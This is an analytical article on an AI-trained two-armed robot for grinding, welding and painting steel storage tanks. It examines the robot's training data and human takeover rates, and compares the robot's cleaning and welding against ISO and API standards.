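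Small errors also add up. Suppose a trained robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance each second of making a mistake it can't recover from. It has a 94% chance of getting through a minute, but less than a 3% chance of getting through an hour. For a 90% chance of lasting an hour, it would have to average no more than one such mistake in about 34,000 seconds. Imitation is weak here because operators rarely make the robot's mistakes, so the recordings seldom show how to recover from them.

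Reinforcement learning deals with this by letting the robot try things and scoring the results, for example by adding points for clean steel and deducting them for gouges. That would be slow and expensive on a real tank, so Shihe wants to do it in simulation. According to 网易's June article, the company builds virtual worksites from pictures and point clouds, which are sets of measured points on a surface. This data captures the shape and look of a wall well enough, but not how firmly the rust clings or how a grinding disc wears. A robot trained on wrong values for either may press too hard or too lightly on real steel.

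In 网易's August interview, Xu favours combining reinforcement learning with a world model. He considers it very unlikely that a universal model of the physical world will be developed from the top down. Instead, he expects specialists to perfect models for their own fields, which others might later join together, and compares this to surrounding the cities from the countryside. Shihe's refusal to develop a base model fits this view. It is also compatible with the claim about China's largest model for special-purpose robots, if Shihe takes a base model from another company and trains it further on its own recordings.

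Buying the base model may prove sensible, because general-purpose models are getting better at controlling robots. *00后做世界模型，还没毕业已拿到百亿估值* (苗, 2026) reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5.2 had a 64.9% success rate on the benchmark RoboDojo Sim. The result started a debate about whether dedicated VLA models can keep their advantage. It is still a long way from work on a tank, where a robot that failed at a third of its tasks would be useless without a person on hand.

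### Stepping in only when something goes wrong

Shihe intends to keep that person, but once the algorithms are good enough, the robot is supposed to do most tasks alone, with an engineer taking over only in unusual situations. The labor saved depends on how often the engineer has to take over. If a robot needs two minutes of help after every ten minutes of independent work, it takes up a sixth of an engineer's time, so one engineer could in theory look after six robots. In practice the number would be lower, because two robots will sometimes need help at once. If a robot needs a minute of help after every two minutes of work, one engineer could look after three at most.

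The robot also has to detect when something has gone wrong. An engineer who has been watching other screens needs several seconds to understand the situation, and in that time a grinder pressed against one spot can seriously damage the steel. The arm therefore has to lift the tool off the surface before the robot alerts the engineer.

Experiments on real robots suggest that such interventions also help with training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had people demonstrate tasks such as pressing a memory module into a circuit board. The robot then practised while a person watched and took over when it went wrong, and the learning algorithm used both the robot's attempts and the corrections. For most tasks, 1 to 2.5 hours of practice brought the success rate close to 100%. On average, the robots succeeded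 twice as often as with the comparison methods, which included imitation learning, and worked 1.8 times as fast.

This is encouraging for Shihe because the tasks involved contact and needed hours of data rather than the years one might have expected. But the robots repeated one task at a time in a laboratory, and their success or failure was immediately visible on camera. On a tank, each patch of rust is different, and a weld that looks good may have an internal flaw that only an inspection will find.

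*Reactive Diffusion Policy* (Xue, Ren and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing sense of touch. Operators demonstrated tasks such as peeling and wiping while a headset displayed the measured contact forces in their view. The trained controller has a slow layer that plans a short stretch of movement from camera images and a fast layer that corrects it from touch readings as the arm moves. It performed better than controllers that carried out each planned stretch without correction. Wiping is perhaps the closest of these tasks to grinding, because the tool has to keep a steady pressure as it moves across a surface, but wiping involves far smaller forces and no sparks.

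### What crawlers can teach two arms

Nearly all of Pu's training data must come from Shihe's older single-purpose machines. The average speed in the data is 225 metres an hour, or about 6 cm a second, which is believable for a crawler that cleans a strip of steel as it drives but much too fast for a robot that parks and works with its arms. Such a robot would cover only 3 metres an hour if it moved half a metre every ten minutes. The dates also fit, because Shihe has collected data from its robots through an online platform since 2019, and the tank robot appeared only in 2026.

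Those older machines also did different work. Xu told 网易 in June that they mainly strip whole surfaces, where speed matters more than precision, and that this work makes up about 30% of ship repair. Shihe built the new robot for the other 70%, in which workers treat scattered patches of rust one at a time. The archive therefore has the most material on whole-surface stripping, where the arms are least needed.

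Some of the crawler data should still be useful. A model can learn to recognise rust, seams and obstacles from pictures of thousands of hulls and about a thousand tanks, whatever machine took them. Records of wheel movements can help the new base drive and detect slipping. But a crawler's log contains only wheel speeds and perhaps the state of one tool, while the tank robot needs commands for twelve arm joints. The log has no examples of turning a wrist around a pipe connection or keeping one arm out of the other's way.

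zhangxinyue (2026), on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, quotes a speaker named Wang who rejects the whole idea of sharing a brain between different robot bodies, since humans and dogs don't share one either. That goes too far for image recognition, which depends little on the body. For movement and force, the objection is a strong one.

A later claim of more than 2 million operating hours is twenty times Pu's figure of 100,000. If both figures count the same thing, the robots would have needed to work another 1.9 million hours after April. Even if they had until early December, that would take about 1,000 robots working eight hours every day. The Jiangxi factory reported selling just over 200 machines and sets of equipment in the first half of the year.

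The two figures probably count different things. According to 网易's June article, cleaning a 100,000-tonne cargo ship takes about 20 robots and three days. Assuming ten-hour shifts, that is 600 robot-hours per ship, or 6 million for the 10,000 ships Shihe claims to have treated. Even 2 million hours looks low by comparison, though many of the jobs may have been smaller. The 100,000 hours would cover only 167 such ships, so they may be the part of the work for which Shihe has usable recordings. If so, they are a better guide to the company's training data than the 2 million hours, which indicate how much its robots have worked.

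Neither number shows how many hours of two-armed work Shihe has recorded. One robot under remote control for six hours a day, 250 days a year, would produce 1,500 hours of recordings. At that rate, ten robots would need almost seven years to record 100,000 hours.

### Getting paid to collect data

Most robotics start-ups have to pay people to demonstrate tasks, while carmakers get driving data from their customers for free. Xu's company, Shihe, claims to do better than both, because shipyards and plant owners pay it for work that produces the data. The recordings also come from real sites, with dirt and wind, and show steel that needed cleaning. Shihe can keep collecting data as long as its robots make money, whereas a start-up that relies on investors has to stop when their money runs out.

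The approach has drawbacks that the company mentions less often. Customers pay for finished work, so operators will avoid the risky attempts that a model could learn the most from. Much of the data will also be repetitive, because after the first hundred hours on a flat wall, the thousandth adds little. And the data grows only as fast as sales. Pudu, a Shenzhen maker of delivery and cleaning robots that also trains models on data from its machines, has shipped over 120,000 robots, according to China Securities Journal.

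Others in the industry doubt that anyone has enough data yet. Peng Zhihui, the president of the robot maker AgiBot, told the same newspaper that embodied AI has 1,000 to 100,000 times less data than language models get from internet text. 主编24小时在线 (2026), in *5位百亿估值具身智能公司CEO的共识与分歧*, reported that data emerged as the main bottleneck in a June panel discussion among the heads of five robotics companies. One of them, Xu Huazhe, saw the field moving from VLA models to world models, which need even more resources. The accounting firm PwC (普华永道), in *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026), says the main obstacle for Chinese makers is the difficulty of feeding data from working robots back into training.

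Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, disagrees. In a speech published by Geopolitechs, he argued that the industry pays too much attention to data and too little to the models, and that VLA models have shown their limits. 郝, 汤 and 郑 (2026) write in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* that good data are hard to collect and that the models are hard to build and train. They suggest combining real with simulated data, as Shihe is trying to do, and developing models that adapt to a new task from a few examples.

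Peng's gap concerns general-purpose robots. A machine that only works on steel walls needs far less data, and the laboratory results of Luo and colleagues show how little can be enough for one narrow task. But Shihe lacks the right kind of data, from arms pressing tools against steel. Deng Jingyu, the manager of the Jiangxi factory, told 江西日报 that the company wants to build one of China's first large databases of forceful contact work within two years.

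## Removing rust and repainting

Steel needs cleaning before welding or painting. Rust holds water, and paint and grease burn, so a welding arc passing over them releases hydrogen and other gases that can leave pores or cracks in the seam. Welders therefore grind a narrow band on either side of the joint down to bare metal. Painting has stricter requirements because the coating has to stick for years. Rust, salt, dust and grease all shorten the coating's life, as does mill scale, the grey oxide layer that forms on steel during hot rolling. Salt draws water through the paint and causes blisters. The steel also has to be slightly rough so that the paint can grip it.

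### Grades of clean steel

Contracts usually specify cleanliness by the grades in ISO 8501-1, *Preparation of steel substrates before application of paints and related products* (2007), published by the International Organization for Standardization. The standard has four grades for uncleaned steel, from A (intact mill scale, hardly any rust) to D (scale rusted away, pits visible all over). Further grades describe the steel after cleaning.

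| Grade | Method | What the naked eye should see |
|---|---|---|
| Sa 2 | Blasting | Most scale, rust and old paint gone, the rest firmly attached |
| Sa 2½ | Blasting | Only slight stains left, as spots or stripes |
| Sa 3 | Blasting | No traces, an even metallic colour |
| St 2 | Hand or power tools | Loose scale, rust and paint gone |
| St 3 | Hand or power tools | As St 2, but worked until the metal shines through |

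St 3 is a much lower standard than Sa 2½ because it allows firmly attached rust to stay. A grinder can clean steel better than St 3 requires, but the 2007 edition has no grade for that. ISO's draft third edition (2025) adds separate "Ma" grades for power tools to cover it. The draft also gives rough limits for stains on blasted steel, up to 10% of the surface for Sa 2½ and up to 33% for Sa 2. National standards bodies finished voting on the draft in March 2026, but ISO still lists the 2007 edition as current, so a contract signed now would normally use Sa and St.

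Inspectors grade the steel by holding printed reference photographs next to it. ISO leaves these photographs out of the electronic edition of its standard because screens change how they look. The robot's operator sees the wall only through a headset, so someone still has to go up and inspect the steel in person unless the parties agree to accept camera images.

A wall can pass a visual inspection for Sa 2½ and still be too salty or too smooth to paint, because invisible salt (ISO 8502) and roughness (ISO 8503) have their own standards.

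### Grit, water or a grinder

Abrasive blasting fires grit at the steel. In one pass, it removes rust and mill scale, reaches into pits and leaves a rough surface. Its drawbacks are dust and waste. At roughly 40 kg of grit per square metre, the example tank's 2,500 square metres of outside wall would need about 100 tonnes. Machines that vacuum up the grit can reuse it.

High-pressure water makes no dust and washes off salt, which dry methods can't fully remove. But it only uncovers the roughness that earlier blasting left on the steel, without adding any, so it suits repainting better than new plate. The wet steel also starts to rust again within hours.

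In an interview with GeekPark that 网易 carried in August, Xu said that Shihe Robotics' ship crawler uses water at 3,000 bar and 40 litres a minute, with a recoil of over 100 kg. The pump has to put 200 kW into the water, which leaves the nozzle at about 775 metres a second. The recoil should be about 520 newtons, the weight of 53 kg, so Xu's figure seems high by a factor of two. Even 520 newtons is too much for a light arm, because a jet held 0.7 m from the shoulder would load that joint with 360 newton-metres. A crawler can have its nozzles mounted close to the chassis, inside a hood that sucks up the water, and drive in long strips.

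Grinding needs far less force and equipment, and a disc can follow awkward edges, so it suits a robot arm. But it is slow over large areas and leaves salt behind. A worn disc can also polish the steel, which ISO warns against in the draft.

An arm can also remove rust by blasting. *面向储罐异形结构的智能除锈机器人系统设计与应用* (2026) describes a magnetic crawler for oil and gas tanks with one six-jointed arm, a tool that presses with constant force, and blasting equipment that recovers its grit. The robot cleaned 20 to 30 square metres an hour to Sa 2½, including around the stiffening rings that stop ordinary crawlers. At that rate, the example wall would take 83 to 125 hours. Sa 2½ is a blasting grade, so the result presumably comes from the grit and is of little use for estimating a grinder's speed.

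### Pressing evenly on a curved wall

How fast a disc cuts depends on more than how hard the arm pushes. Zhang, Lehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Feedback for Closed-Loop Force Control in Robotic Grinding*, start from the Preston equation, which gives the depth of material removed per second as

*h* = *kFv*/*A*,

where *F* is the pressing force, *v* the speed of the disc across the steel, *A* the contact area and *k* a number that depends on the material and the disc. Too little force only rubs the surface, and too much burns it. Their controller regulates force at right angles to the surface and position along it.

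Most gouges happen because the contact area *A* shrinks. If a disc tilts until it touches along one edge, *A* may fall to a tenth of its normal size, and the disc cuts ten times as deep at the same force. On a wall of 20 m radius, moving the tool half a metre sideways changes the direction of the surface by 1.4°. A 125 mm disc that didn't turn to match would stand 3 mm off the steel at one edge. A soft pad might absorb that gap, but a hard disc would dig in, so the wrist has to turn as the arm sweeps.

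The wall also falls away by 6 mm over that half metre. With the soft-spring control described earlier, set to a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre and a force of 40 newtons in the middle of the sweep, the force would drop to about 27 newtons at the edge. A stiff arm would lose contact. The controller has to correct the aim using a model of the wall or the measured force.

A worn disc removes less steel at the same pressure, so constant force doesn't ensure constant removal. Zhang and colleagues attached a 20-dollar contact microphone to a small grinder and trained a neural network to estimate the force from the sound. As discs wore, the amount removed was four times as consistent with the microphone as with a 4,400-dollar force sensor, probably because the sound follows the motor's speed, which drops when the disc cuts into the surface. They used a hobby-sized tool at a few newtons, with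 the arm bolted to a bench, so the network would need retraining for a rust grinder on a tank.

A movable base adds its own errors. In *On Shaky Ground* (2026), the same researchers pressed a sander against a wall from light wheeled carts. With the wheels free, the tool delivered only 54 to 70% of the commanded 100 newtons and drifted about 100 mm, enough to miss a small rust spot. Locking the wheels raised the force to 88 to 101% and cut further drift to about 1 mm. They ran each test only once. The carts lost force because they rolled away from the wall. On the tank robot, magnets pulling with several kilonewtons would prevent this, but sideways drag from the disc could still roll the robot along the steel, so it should grind with its brakes on.

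Other researchers have taught robots to vary the force. In *Robotic Grinding Skills Learning Based on Geodesic Length Dynamic Motion Primitives* (2025), a robot learned from demonstrations to press harder where paint was thick and more lightly where it was thin, to avoid wearing through the filler underneath. *DecompGrind* (2026) describes a method that needs few demonstrations because it plans the cuts separately from the force. The method works along straight lines and has trouble with cylindrical faces, but vertical strokes on a tank are straight. In *Magnetic-Wheeled Pipe-Climbing Robot for Power-Tool Rust Removal* (2026), a student team, Feng, Yang and colleagues, measured tool pressure with a simple load cell, so sensing the force need not be expensive.

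### Whole walls and scattered spots

Chinese shipyards call stripping a whole surface *mǎn pá* and treating scattered patches *diǎn pá*. Shihe puts the split between them at about 30% to 70%, but it isn't clear whether this refers to the number of ships or the amount of work. In a June article by the business outlet 创业邦, carried by 网易, Xu said ships needing spot treatment make up about 70% of ship repair, whereas 江西日报 applied the percentages to the amount of rust-removal work. If a spot-treated ship needs work on a tenth of its hull, 70% of the ships would account for only 19% of the cleaned area. Neither article gives the data behind the estimate, and Shihe is selling a machine for spot treatment.

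Whatever the exact split, an arm can repair a small rust spot while removing less sound paint than a crawler. To clean a spot 5 cm across, or 25 square centimetres of rust, a crawler that cleans a strip 22 cm wide removes at least 480 square centimetres of coating, nearly all of it sound paint that someone then has to replace. An arm can grind the spot and taper the edge of the surrounding paint. It can also reach behind a pipe or into a corner where a wide cleaning head doesn't fit. Shihe claims that its hull crawler covers over 98% of a ship (Ma, 2026, *Chinese robotics is quietly cornering a new niche. How will shipyards benefit?*), and the rest is probably in such places.

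None of this applies directly to the Tangshan site, where the tank was new. Builders commonly have plates blasted and primed in a workshop, and if this one did, there would have been little rust for the robot to remove. The weld seams would still need cleaning, because welding burns the primer and leaves spatter. On the example tank, a band 20 cm wide along all 1,140 m of seam covers 228 square metres, or 9% of the outside wall. These bands are long, straight and marked on the drawings, so a narrow crawler could clean most of them without AI or arms. If the plates arrived with their mill scale intact, a grinder would be the wrong tool, because ISO considers grades St 2 and St 3 unachievable on such steel.

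An old tank is more like the shipyard case. Rust tends to start where water collects, such as on stiffening rings and around pipe connections, and the paint between these spots may last for years more.

ISO also grades spot cleaning and weld seams separately. Part 2 of its standard (1994) covers painted steel that workers have cleaned only in places, and Part 3 (2025) covers welds and edges. A contract for treating spots or seams therefore needs to specify more than "Sa 2½".

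### From a red patch to a coat of primer

江西日报 reported that the robot's software colours the camera picture of a ship's plate red for rust, yellow for loose dust and green for sound areas. Colouring the picture this way is a standard computer vision task, in which a network assigns each pixel to a category. The robot then plans where to grind hard and where to sweep lightly. Because the network uses only what the camera shows, it marks rust under intact paint green, cannot detect salt, and may mark a brown streak from a rusty bolt red even if the paint beneath is fine.

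Shihe hasn't published an error rate, but even a low one would leave large areas wrongly treated. Suppose 5% of the example wall is rusty. Software that finds 95% of the rust would miss about 6 square metres. If it also marked 2% of the sound paint as rust, the robot would grind off 47 square metres unnecessarily. An operator checking the picture could catch many of these mistakes, which is another reason to keep an operator.

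The 创业邦 article also says the robot is meant to grind off loose rust, inspect the steel, weld and regrind any flaws it finds, and then paint. This order makes sense, because a probe needs clean steel and welding would ruin fresh paint. But the article doesn't mention a second inspection after welding, or removing the dust before painting, which ISO requires.

Each step needs a different tool. At the Jiangxi factory, the tool change took under three minutes, and the robot then sprayed primer onto the clean plate. On a tank, the robot must also climb down and back up. At 6 cm a second, that takes 11 minutes from a height of 20 m, so each change takes about 14 minutes. Tool changes alone could add an hour to the repair of one patch. It is quicker to grind all the patches, then inspect them all, then paint them all, but the first patches may have rusted again before the robot paints them.

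Carrying several tools at once avoids this. The robot at Wudongde carries a grinding head, a debris collector and a spray nozzle, according to China Youth Daily. The tank robot could hold a tool in each hand, and IT168 described it grinding with the left and welding with the right. Grinding and spraying at the same time would work poorly, because the dust would settle in the wet paint.

Spraying needs steady movement more than force. A nozzle that delivers half a litre a minute over a band 25 cm wide, moving at 40 cm a second, leaves a wet film about 83 micrometres thick, ignoring paint lost to the wind. If the arm slows by a fifth, the film thickens to 104 micrometres and may start to run. A trained arm should hold its speed better than a tired worker on a rope.

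### What goes wrong

| Fault | Usual cause | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rust | Glare, shadow, or rust hidden under paint | Compare the cleaned steel with ISO's photographs |
| Gouged plate | A tilted disc, or an arm that stays too long in one place | Depth gauge or ultrasonic thickness reading |
| Polished steel | A worn disc or too many passes | Roughness gauge |
| Dust under the paint | No vacuuming, or grinding nearby | Press clear tape onto the steel and examine it before painting |
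| Salt under the paint | Dry cleaning only | Rinse a small area and measure how well the water conducts electricity |
| Fresh rust | Water jetting, dew, or a long wait | Look again just before painting, and compare the steel's temperature with the dew point |

A gouge matters most near the top of the tank, where the wall is thinner. A gouge half a millimetre deep removes about 2% of the thickness of a 22 mm plate at the foot of the wall, but 8% of a 6 mm plate higher up. Dew, which made the Wudongde robot slip, also causes problems for paint. Painters usually wait until the steel is at least 3°C above the dew point, so on humid mornings the robot may have to grind first and paint in the afternoon.

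Most of these tests involve touching the wall. A robot arm could hold the gauges, but Xinhua's list of tools for the tank robot includes neither a roughness gauge nor a salt test. Without them, a person has to go up and test the wall after the robot has worked on it, or the customer has to accept the coating without those checks.

No published result shows how well the tank robot cleans. Shihe has not released its cleaning rate, cleanliness grade, roughness or grinding force, or the thickness or adhesion of its paint. 江西日报 reported the coloured picture, the tool change and the coat of primer after visiting the factory, but didn't make clear whether the robot that changed tools had arms. Ma's figures, including a fivefold gain in speed over manual work, are for the hull crawler. The sequence of jobs doesn't by itself require two arms. In September, Xinhua's *China propels robots onto industrial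 frontlines with real-world applications* (2026) described a boxy crawler from the Tianjin firm BingooRobot removing rust, inspecting and spraying on a petrochemical tank, also without giving results.

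## Welding the seams and checking them for flaws

Welding is harder to hand over to a robot than grinding because a crack or pocket of slag inside a seam isn't visible from the surface, and the seam has to hold back thousands of tonnes of liquid. Tank codes therefore set rules for preparing, welding and testing seams.

Many builders follow API 650, the American Petroleum Institute's *Welded Tanks for Oil Storage*. The limits quoted below come from its eleventh edition (2007, with amendments up to 2011). The fourteenth edition (2025) has replaced it, so anyone building a tank should check the numbers there. The Chinese equivalent is GB 50128, the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development's *Code for construction and acceptance of vertical cylindrical steel welded storage tanks* (2014), which the standards library 工标库 lists as current. It would normally apply to a petrochemical tank in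 Tangshan, unless the liquid is highly hazardous.

### From plate edge to finished seam

Builders bevel the edges of the plates so that neighbouring plates form a groove for the weld metal. If they cut the bevel with a flame, the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development requires them to remove the hardened layer the flame leaves. The plates must also line up. API allows a step of no more than 1.5 mm at a vertical seam in plates up to 16 mm thick.

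An electric arc then melts the edges of the groove together with a metal wire or rod. The first pass, called the root, joins the plates at the bottom of the groove. Filling passes build up the metal, and a capping pass covers it and leaves a slight ridge. Many processes leave a glassy slag on each pass that the welder has to clean off before the next one. API requires the weld to fuse through the full thickness of the wall, so welders usually weld from both sides and clean the back of the root before starting the second side. A robot that does this has to climb the inside of the tank as well as the outside.

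The heat that goes into each millimetre of seam is

*Q* = *ηVI*/*v*,

where *V* is the voltage of the arc, *I* the current, *v* the travel speed and *η* the share of the heat that reaches the steel. A welder working with a coated rod at 24 volts and 130 amps, moving at 2 mm a second, puts in about 1.2 kilojoules per millimetre if *η* is 0.8. With too little heat, the metal doesn't fuse properly or cools so fast that the steel next to it turns brittle. Too much heat makes the grains in the steel coarser, which also reduces its toughness.

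Gravity limits the size of the molten pool. Surface tension can hold liquid steel on a wall up to a height of roughly √(*γ*/*ρg*), or about 5 mm, where *γ* is the surface tension, *ρ* the density and *g* the acceleration of gravity. A taller pool sags. On a vertical seam, the welder works upwards so that the metal that has just solidified forms a shelf for the pool above it. On a horizontal seam, the pool sags towards the lower plate, leaving a bulge below and a notch, called an undercut, along the upper edge. Welders avoid this by stacking several thin beads. Builders also often bevel mainly the upper plate, so that the edge of the lower plate serves as a shelf.

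API accepts an undercut of up to 0.8 mm on a horizontal seam but only 0.4 mm on a vertical one. The difference makes sense because the liquid's pressure pulls mainly on the vertical seams.

Weather also makes welding at height difficult. API forbids welding on wet steel, and in high winds unless the crew shields the work. Wind especially affects processes that protect the molten metal with gas, because a breeze of about 2 metres a second can blow the gas away. A robot arm using one of these processes would need a wind shield around its torch.

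### 820 metres of seam

A tank 30 m across and 16 m high, somewhat smaller than the earlier example, has eight rings if it is built of plates 10 m long and 2 m high. The seven horizontal seams between the rings are each 94 m long, or 660 m in total. Each ring needs ten plates, one of them cut short, so there are 80 vertical seams of 2 m, or 160 m in total. The earlier formula gives a thickness of 13 mm at the foot of the wall. A builder might use plates of 14, 12 and 10 mm for the lowest three rings and thinner ones above, with an average of about 9 mm.

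The table gives estimates of how long the arc would have to burn to weld all these seams. The welding speeds and the total number of passes on both sides of the wall are assumed averages for plates of this thickness, not measurements from a tank or the robot.

| Welder | Horizontal seams | Vertical seams | Arc time | Times the arc starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with coated rods | 4 passes at 120 mm a minute | 4 passes at 80 mm a minute | 500 hours | about 20,000 |
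| Robot arm with wire and gas | 3 passes at 250 mm a minute | 3 passes at 150 mm a minute | 185 hours | about 2,500 |
| Dedicated machines | 3 passes at 400 mm a minute | 1 pass at 100 mm a minute | 110 hours | about 100 |

A person also has to change rods, clean off slag and move along the scaffolding. If the arc burns for a quarter of the shift, 500 hours of welding takes 2,000 hours of work, or five weeks for ten welders. Most of the robot's advantage in the table comes from its continuously fed wire. A person with a wire-fed torch could weld at similar speeds, so the robot can only outpace that person by keeping the arc burning for more of the shift.

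Parking the robot uses up some of that time. If the arm can weld one metre of seam from each position, the robot has to park 1,640 times to weld both sides. At three minutes each for driving on and finding the groove, this adds 82 hours. Replacing wire spools adds only about eight hours, since the seams need roughly 480 kg of metal, or 32 spools of 15 kg, and fetching each one from the ground takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. The robot would also have to carry the wire feeder and its spool, some 25 kg, up the wall, because the feeder normally has to sit within a few metres of the torch.

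Dedicated machines have welded tank seams for decades. For horizontal seams, a submerged arc welding carriage hangs from the upper edge of the plates and rolls around the tank, while a belt presses a layer of powder against the wall to cover the arc. For vertical seams, an electrogas welding machine climbs along the groove with a water-cooled copper shoe that holds the molten pool in place, so it can fill the groove in one pass. GB 50128 includes groove shapes for both methods. The vertical seams in the thin upper plates would probably need a different process.

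The electrogas machine is faster than a person welding with a rod, but it puts more heat into the steel. At 35 volts, 400 amps and 100 mm a minute, it puts in 6.7 kilojoules per millimetre, over five times as much. This is presumably one reason API is stricter about mechanised welding of vertical seams. If the tank's design temperature is below 10°C, as it would be in Tangshan, the builder has to test the toughness of the heated steel beside the weld as well as the weld metal. The same rule would apply if a robot did the welding.

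Flaws are likely wherever the arc starts or stops, because the end of a bead tends to shrink into a small crater that can crack. API rejects any weld with a crater crack. On this count, the robot would do much better than a person welding with rods but much worse than a carriage that circles the tank without stopping.

The ministry also recommends spacing the welders or machines evenly around a horizontal seam and having them all work in the same direction. Weld metal shrinks as it cools, and welding from several points at once spreads the distortion. A single robot can't do that, so a builder would need several robots or would have to weld short stretches in a carefully chosen sequence. For long seams on a new tank, the dedicated machines are the better choice.

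### Keeping the torch in the groove

A wire-fed torch has to stay within about a millimetre of the middle of the groove. The robot has to measure the groove's actual position instead of following the drawings, because API allows a tank of this size to be off by 19 mm in radius near the bottom and its wall to bulge or dip by up to 13 mm at a vertical seam.

One method of tracking the seam projects a line of laser light across the groove just ahead of the torch. A camera views the line from an angle, and the kinks in it show the position, width and depth of the groove. If the line is 40 mm ahead of a torch moving at 250 mm a minute, the robot has almost ten seconds to correct its path, so the control delay of about a third of a second, which makes remote grinding difficult, hardly matters. Another method swings the torch from side to side and measures the arc current, which rises as the wire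 gets closer to a wall of the groove. If the rise is the same on both sides, the torch is centred.

Robots in Chinese factories already weld seams well. People's Daily Online's *China's robots move from stage to shop floor* (2026) reports that a laser vision system on welding robots from CSCEC Science and Industry, part of a state construction group, keeps positioning errors within 1 mm, and that more than 99.5% of the welds pass inspection the first time. 新京报's *40年老牌国企破局！具身智能给钢结构焊接换玩法* (2026) describes a steelwork factory in Tianjin where an operator marks a part with a positioning pen and one of 12 robots welds it, adjusting its posture if the part is slightly out of place. The robots come from the start-up 小雨智造, which launched them in July. They are probably the ones that Xinhua's *At your service* (2026) reported that month in more than ten factories making ships, steel structures and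 bridges.

Having the robot follow a marked seam would also suit a tank better than having it copy an operator's wrist movements, because a person's hand trembles and tires over a 20-minute weld, while the robot can hold a constant speed.

The laser measures the groove relative to the robot, so the measurement is valid only while the wheels don't slip. Welding with the brakes on largely prevents slipping. If the base has to roll during the weld, the sensor must keep measuring until the weld is finished. The robot's rubber tyres must also stay off the new seam, which may take many minutes to cool.

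### Magnets near the arc

A welding arc is a current flowing through hot gas, and a magnetic field pushes it sideways. Welders call this arc blow. The force is *BIL*, where *B* is the strength of the field, *I* the current and *L* the length of the arc. In a field of 3 millitesla, the force on a 200-amp arc 5 mm long is only 0.003 newtons, but that is enough to move the gas in it, which weighs a few micrograms. The arc bends, wanders away from the groove or goes out, and spatters metal on the plate. As a rule of thumb, arc blow becomes a problem at 2 to 4 millitesla, about 40 to 80 times the Earth's field.

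The tank robot grips the wall with magnets far stronger than this. In open air, a 100 × 50 × 20 mm neodymium magnet produces about 2.4 millitesla at a distance of 20 cm along its axis. At 50 cm the field drops to 0.15 millitesla, because it falls with the cube of the distance. An arm welding half a metre from the wheels would therefore be safe if there were only air between them.

But the wall is steel, which carries the magnetic field much further than air does. At a groove, the field crosses the gap and can concentrate where the arc burns. The root pass is affected most, because later passes have solid metal underneath that gives the field an easier path. Steel can also stay slightly magnetised after the robot has driven over it, so moving the robot away doesn't always solve the problem.

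Designers can reduce arc blow by arranging the magnets with alternating poles and iron behind them, so that most of the field loops back within the chassis. Alternating current helps with some processes because the magnetic push on the arc reverses with the current. A crew can also measure the field in the groove with a cheap meter before welding and cancel it with a coil of cable. Shipyards have long used small welding carriages with magnetic wheels, so magnets don't rule out a good weld. Shihe Robotics hasn't explained how it deals with arc blow, so a builder should ask for a measurement at the torch with the robot in its working position.

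### One arm grinding, the other welding

CGTN and IT168 both present the robot's ability to grind with one hand while welding with the other as an advantage. Most of the grinder's vibration is too fast to shake the torch much. A disc turning 10,000 times a minute vibrates at 167 hertz. Even if it pushes and pulls on a 30 kg upper body with 10 newtons, the body moves by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, unless some part of the robot resonates at that frequency.

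Slower changes in force are worse. When the disc touches the steel or lifts off, the load on the body changes by the full pressing force. If that force is 100 newtons and the body shifts by 1 mm for every 200 newtons, the torch jumps by half a millimetre, which is half of its tolerance. The controller could compensate by moving the welding arm, but it would need a signal before the contact or a very fast reaction.

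Dirt may be the bigger problem, because a grinder throws out hot metal, abrasive grains and old paint, some of which would land in the groove. A vacuum hood on the grinder can also draw away the gas that protects the weld.

Using a second arm to clean the seam while the first one welds would also save little time. Welding one metre of horizontal seam in three passes takes 12 minutes. If cleaning each pass takes another minute, the saving would be at most three minutes out of 15. It would probably be less, because the second arm can't clean a pass until the slag has solidified and the torch has moved on.

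Running both tools at once looks mainly like a demonstration, but having both on the robot is much more useful, because it can weld, stop, clean and weld again without leaving the seam. With only one arm, it would have to change tools after every pass, and at the earlier estimate of 14 minutes per change, fetching tools would take far longer than welding.

The best use for such a robot may be small jobs that dedicated machines can't do. Builders weld temporary clips to the wall to hold the plates in line. API requires them to remove the clips afterwards, grind down any remains, and fill any tears in the plate with weld metal and grind them smooth. Repairing a faulty seam involves similar steps. Under GB 50128, the crew grinds out a surface flaw and welds the spot if the ground area is lower than the plate. For a flaw inside the seam, they determine its depth, then remove at least 50 mm of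 weld, refill it and repeat the original test. These jobs are short, scattered over the wall and require a grinder, a torch and a probe in turn.

### How inspectors accept a weld

Approval starts before anyone welds the tank, when the builder writes a procedure that specifies the welding process, the steel, the wire and ranges for values such as the current. The builder then follows it to weld a test plate, and a laboratory cuts the plate into pieces and bends and pulls them. If builders want to weld through primer in the groove, API requires them to test the procedure with that brand and thickness of coating.

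The people doing the welding must also qualify. API distinguishes welders, who guide a torch by hand, from operators, who run a welding machine, and tests both. A test passed at one company doesn't count at another. In China, welders of storage tanks must pass the national assessment for special equipment. Someone whose wrist movements are copied by a robot doesn't fit neatly into either of API's groups, because they guide the torch without holding it. The builder and the customer's inspector would have to agree on a test, and the sensible test is to have that person weld a vertical test plate with the same robot.

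The welding procedure is valid only within its tested ranges, and a trained AI model that can set its own current and speed may leave them. It would be simpler to fix the welding settings and let the model only steer the torch. Even then, a customer could reasonably ask for a new test plate after a software update.

Inspectors first look at the finished weld. API allows no surface cracks and at most one cluster of pores, up to 2.5 mm across, in any 10 cm of seam. On plates 13 to 25 mm thick, the weld ridge may be up to 3 mm high on a vertical seam and 5 mm on a horizontal one.

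X-rays can show flaws inside a weld, but API doesn't require them everywhere on a tank like this. In the example, the inspector would take two X-rays on each vertical seam of the lowest ring and one wherever seams cross in plates thicker than 10 mm. The rest would be spot checks, about every 30 m along vertical seams and every 60 m along horizontal ones. The roughly 80 X-rays would each show at least 15 cm of weld and together cover about 12 m, or 1.5% of the seams.

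Spot checks are good at catching a mistake that the robot makes everywhere, because almost any picture will show it, but they can easily miss a rare one. If the torch drifts off and spoils 5 m of a horizontal seam in the upper rings, a spot check has about a one in twelve chance of landing on that stretch. With a log of the robot's welding current, voltage and torch position, the inspector could find where something unusual happened and take the next picture there.

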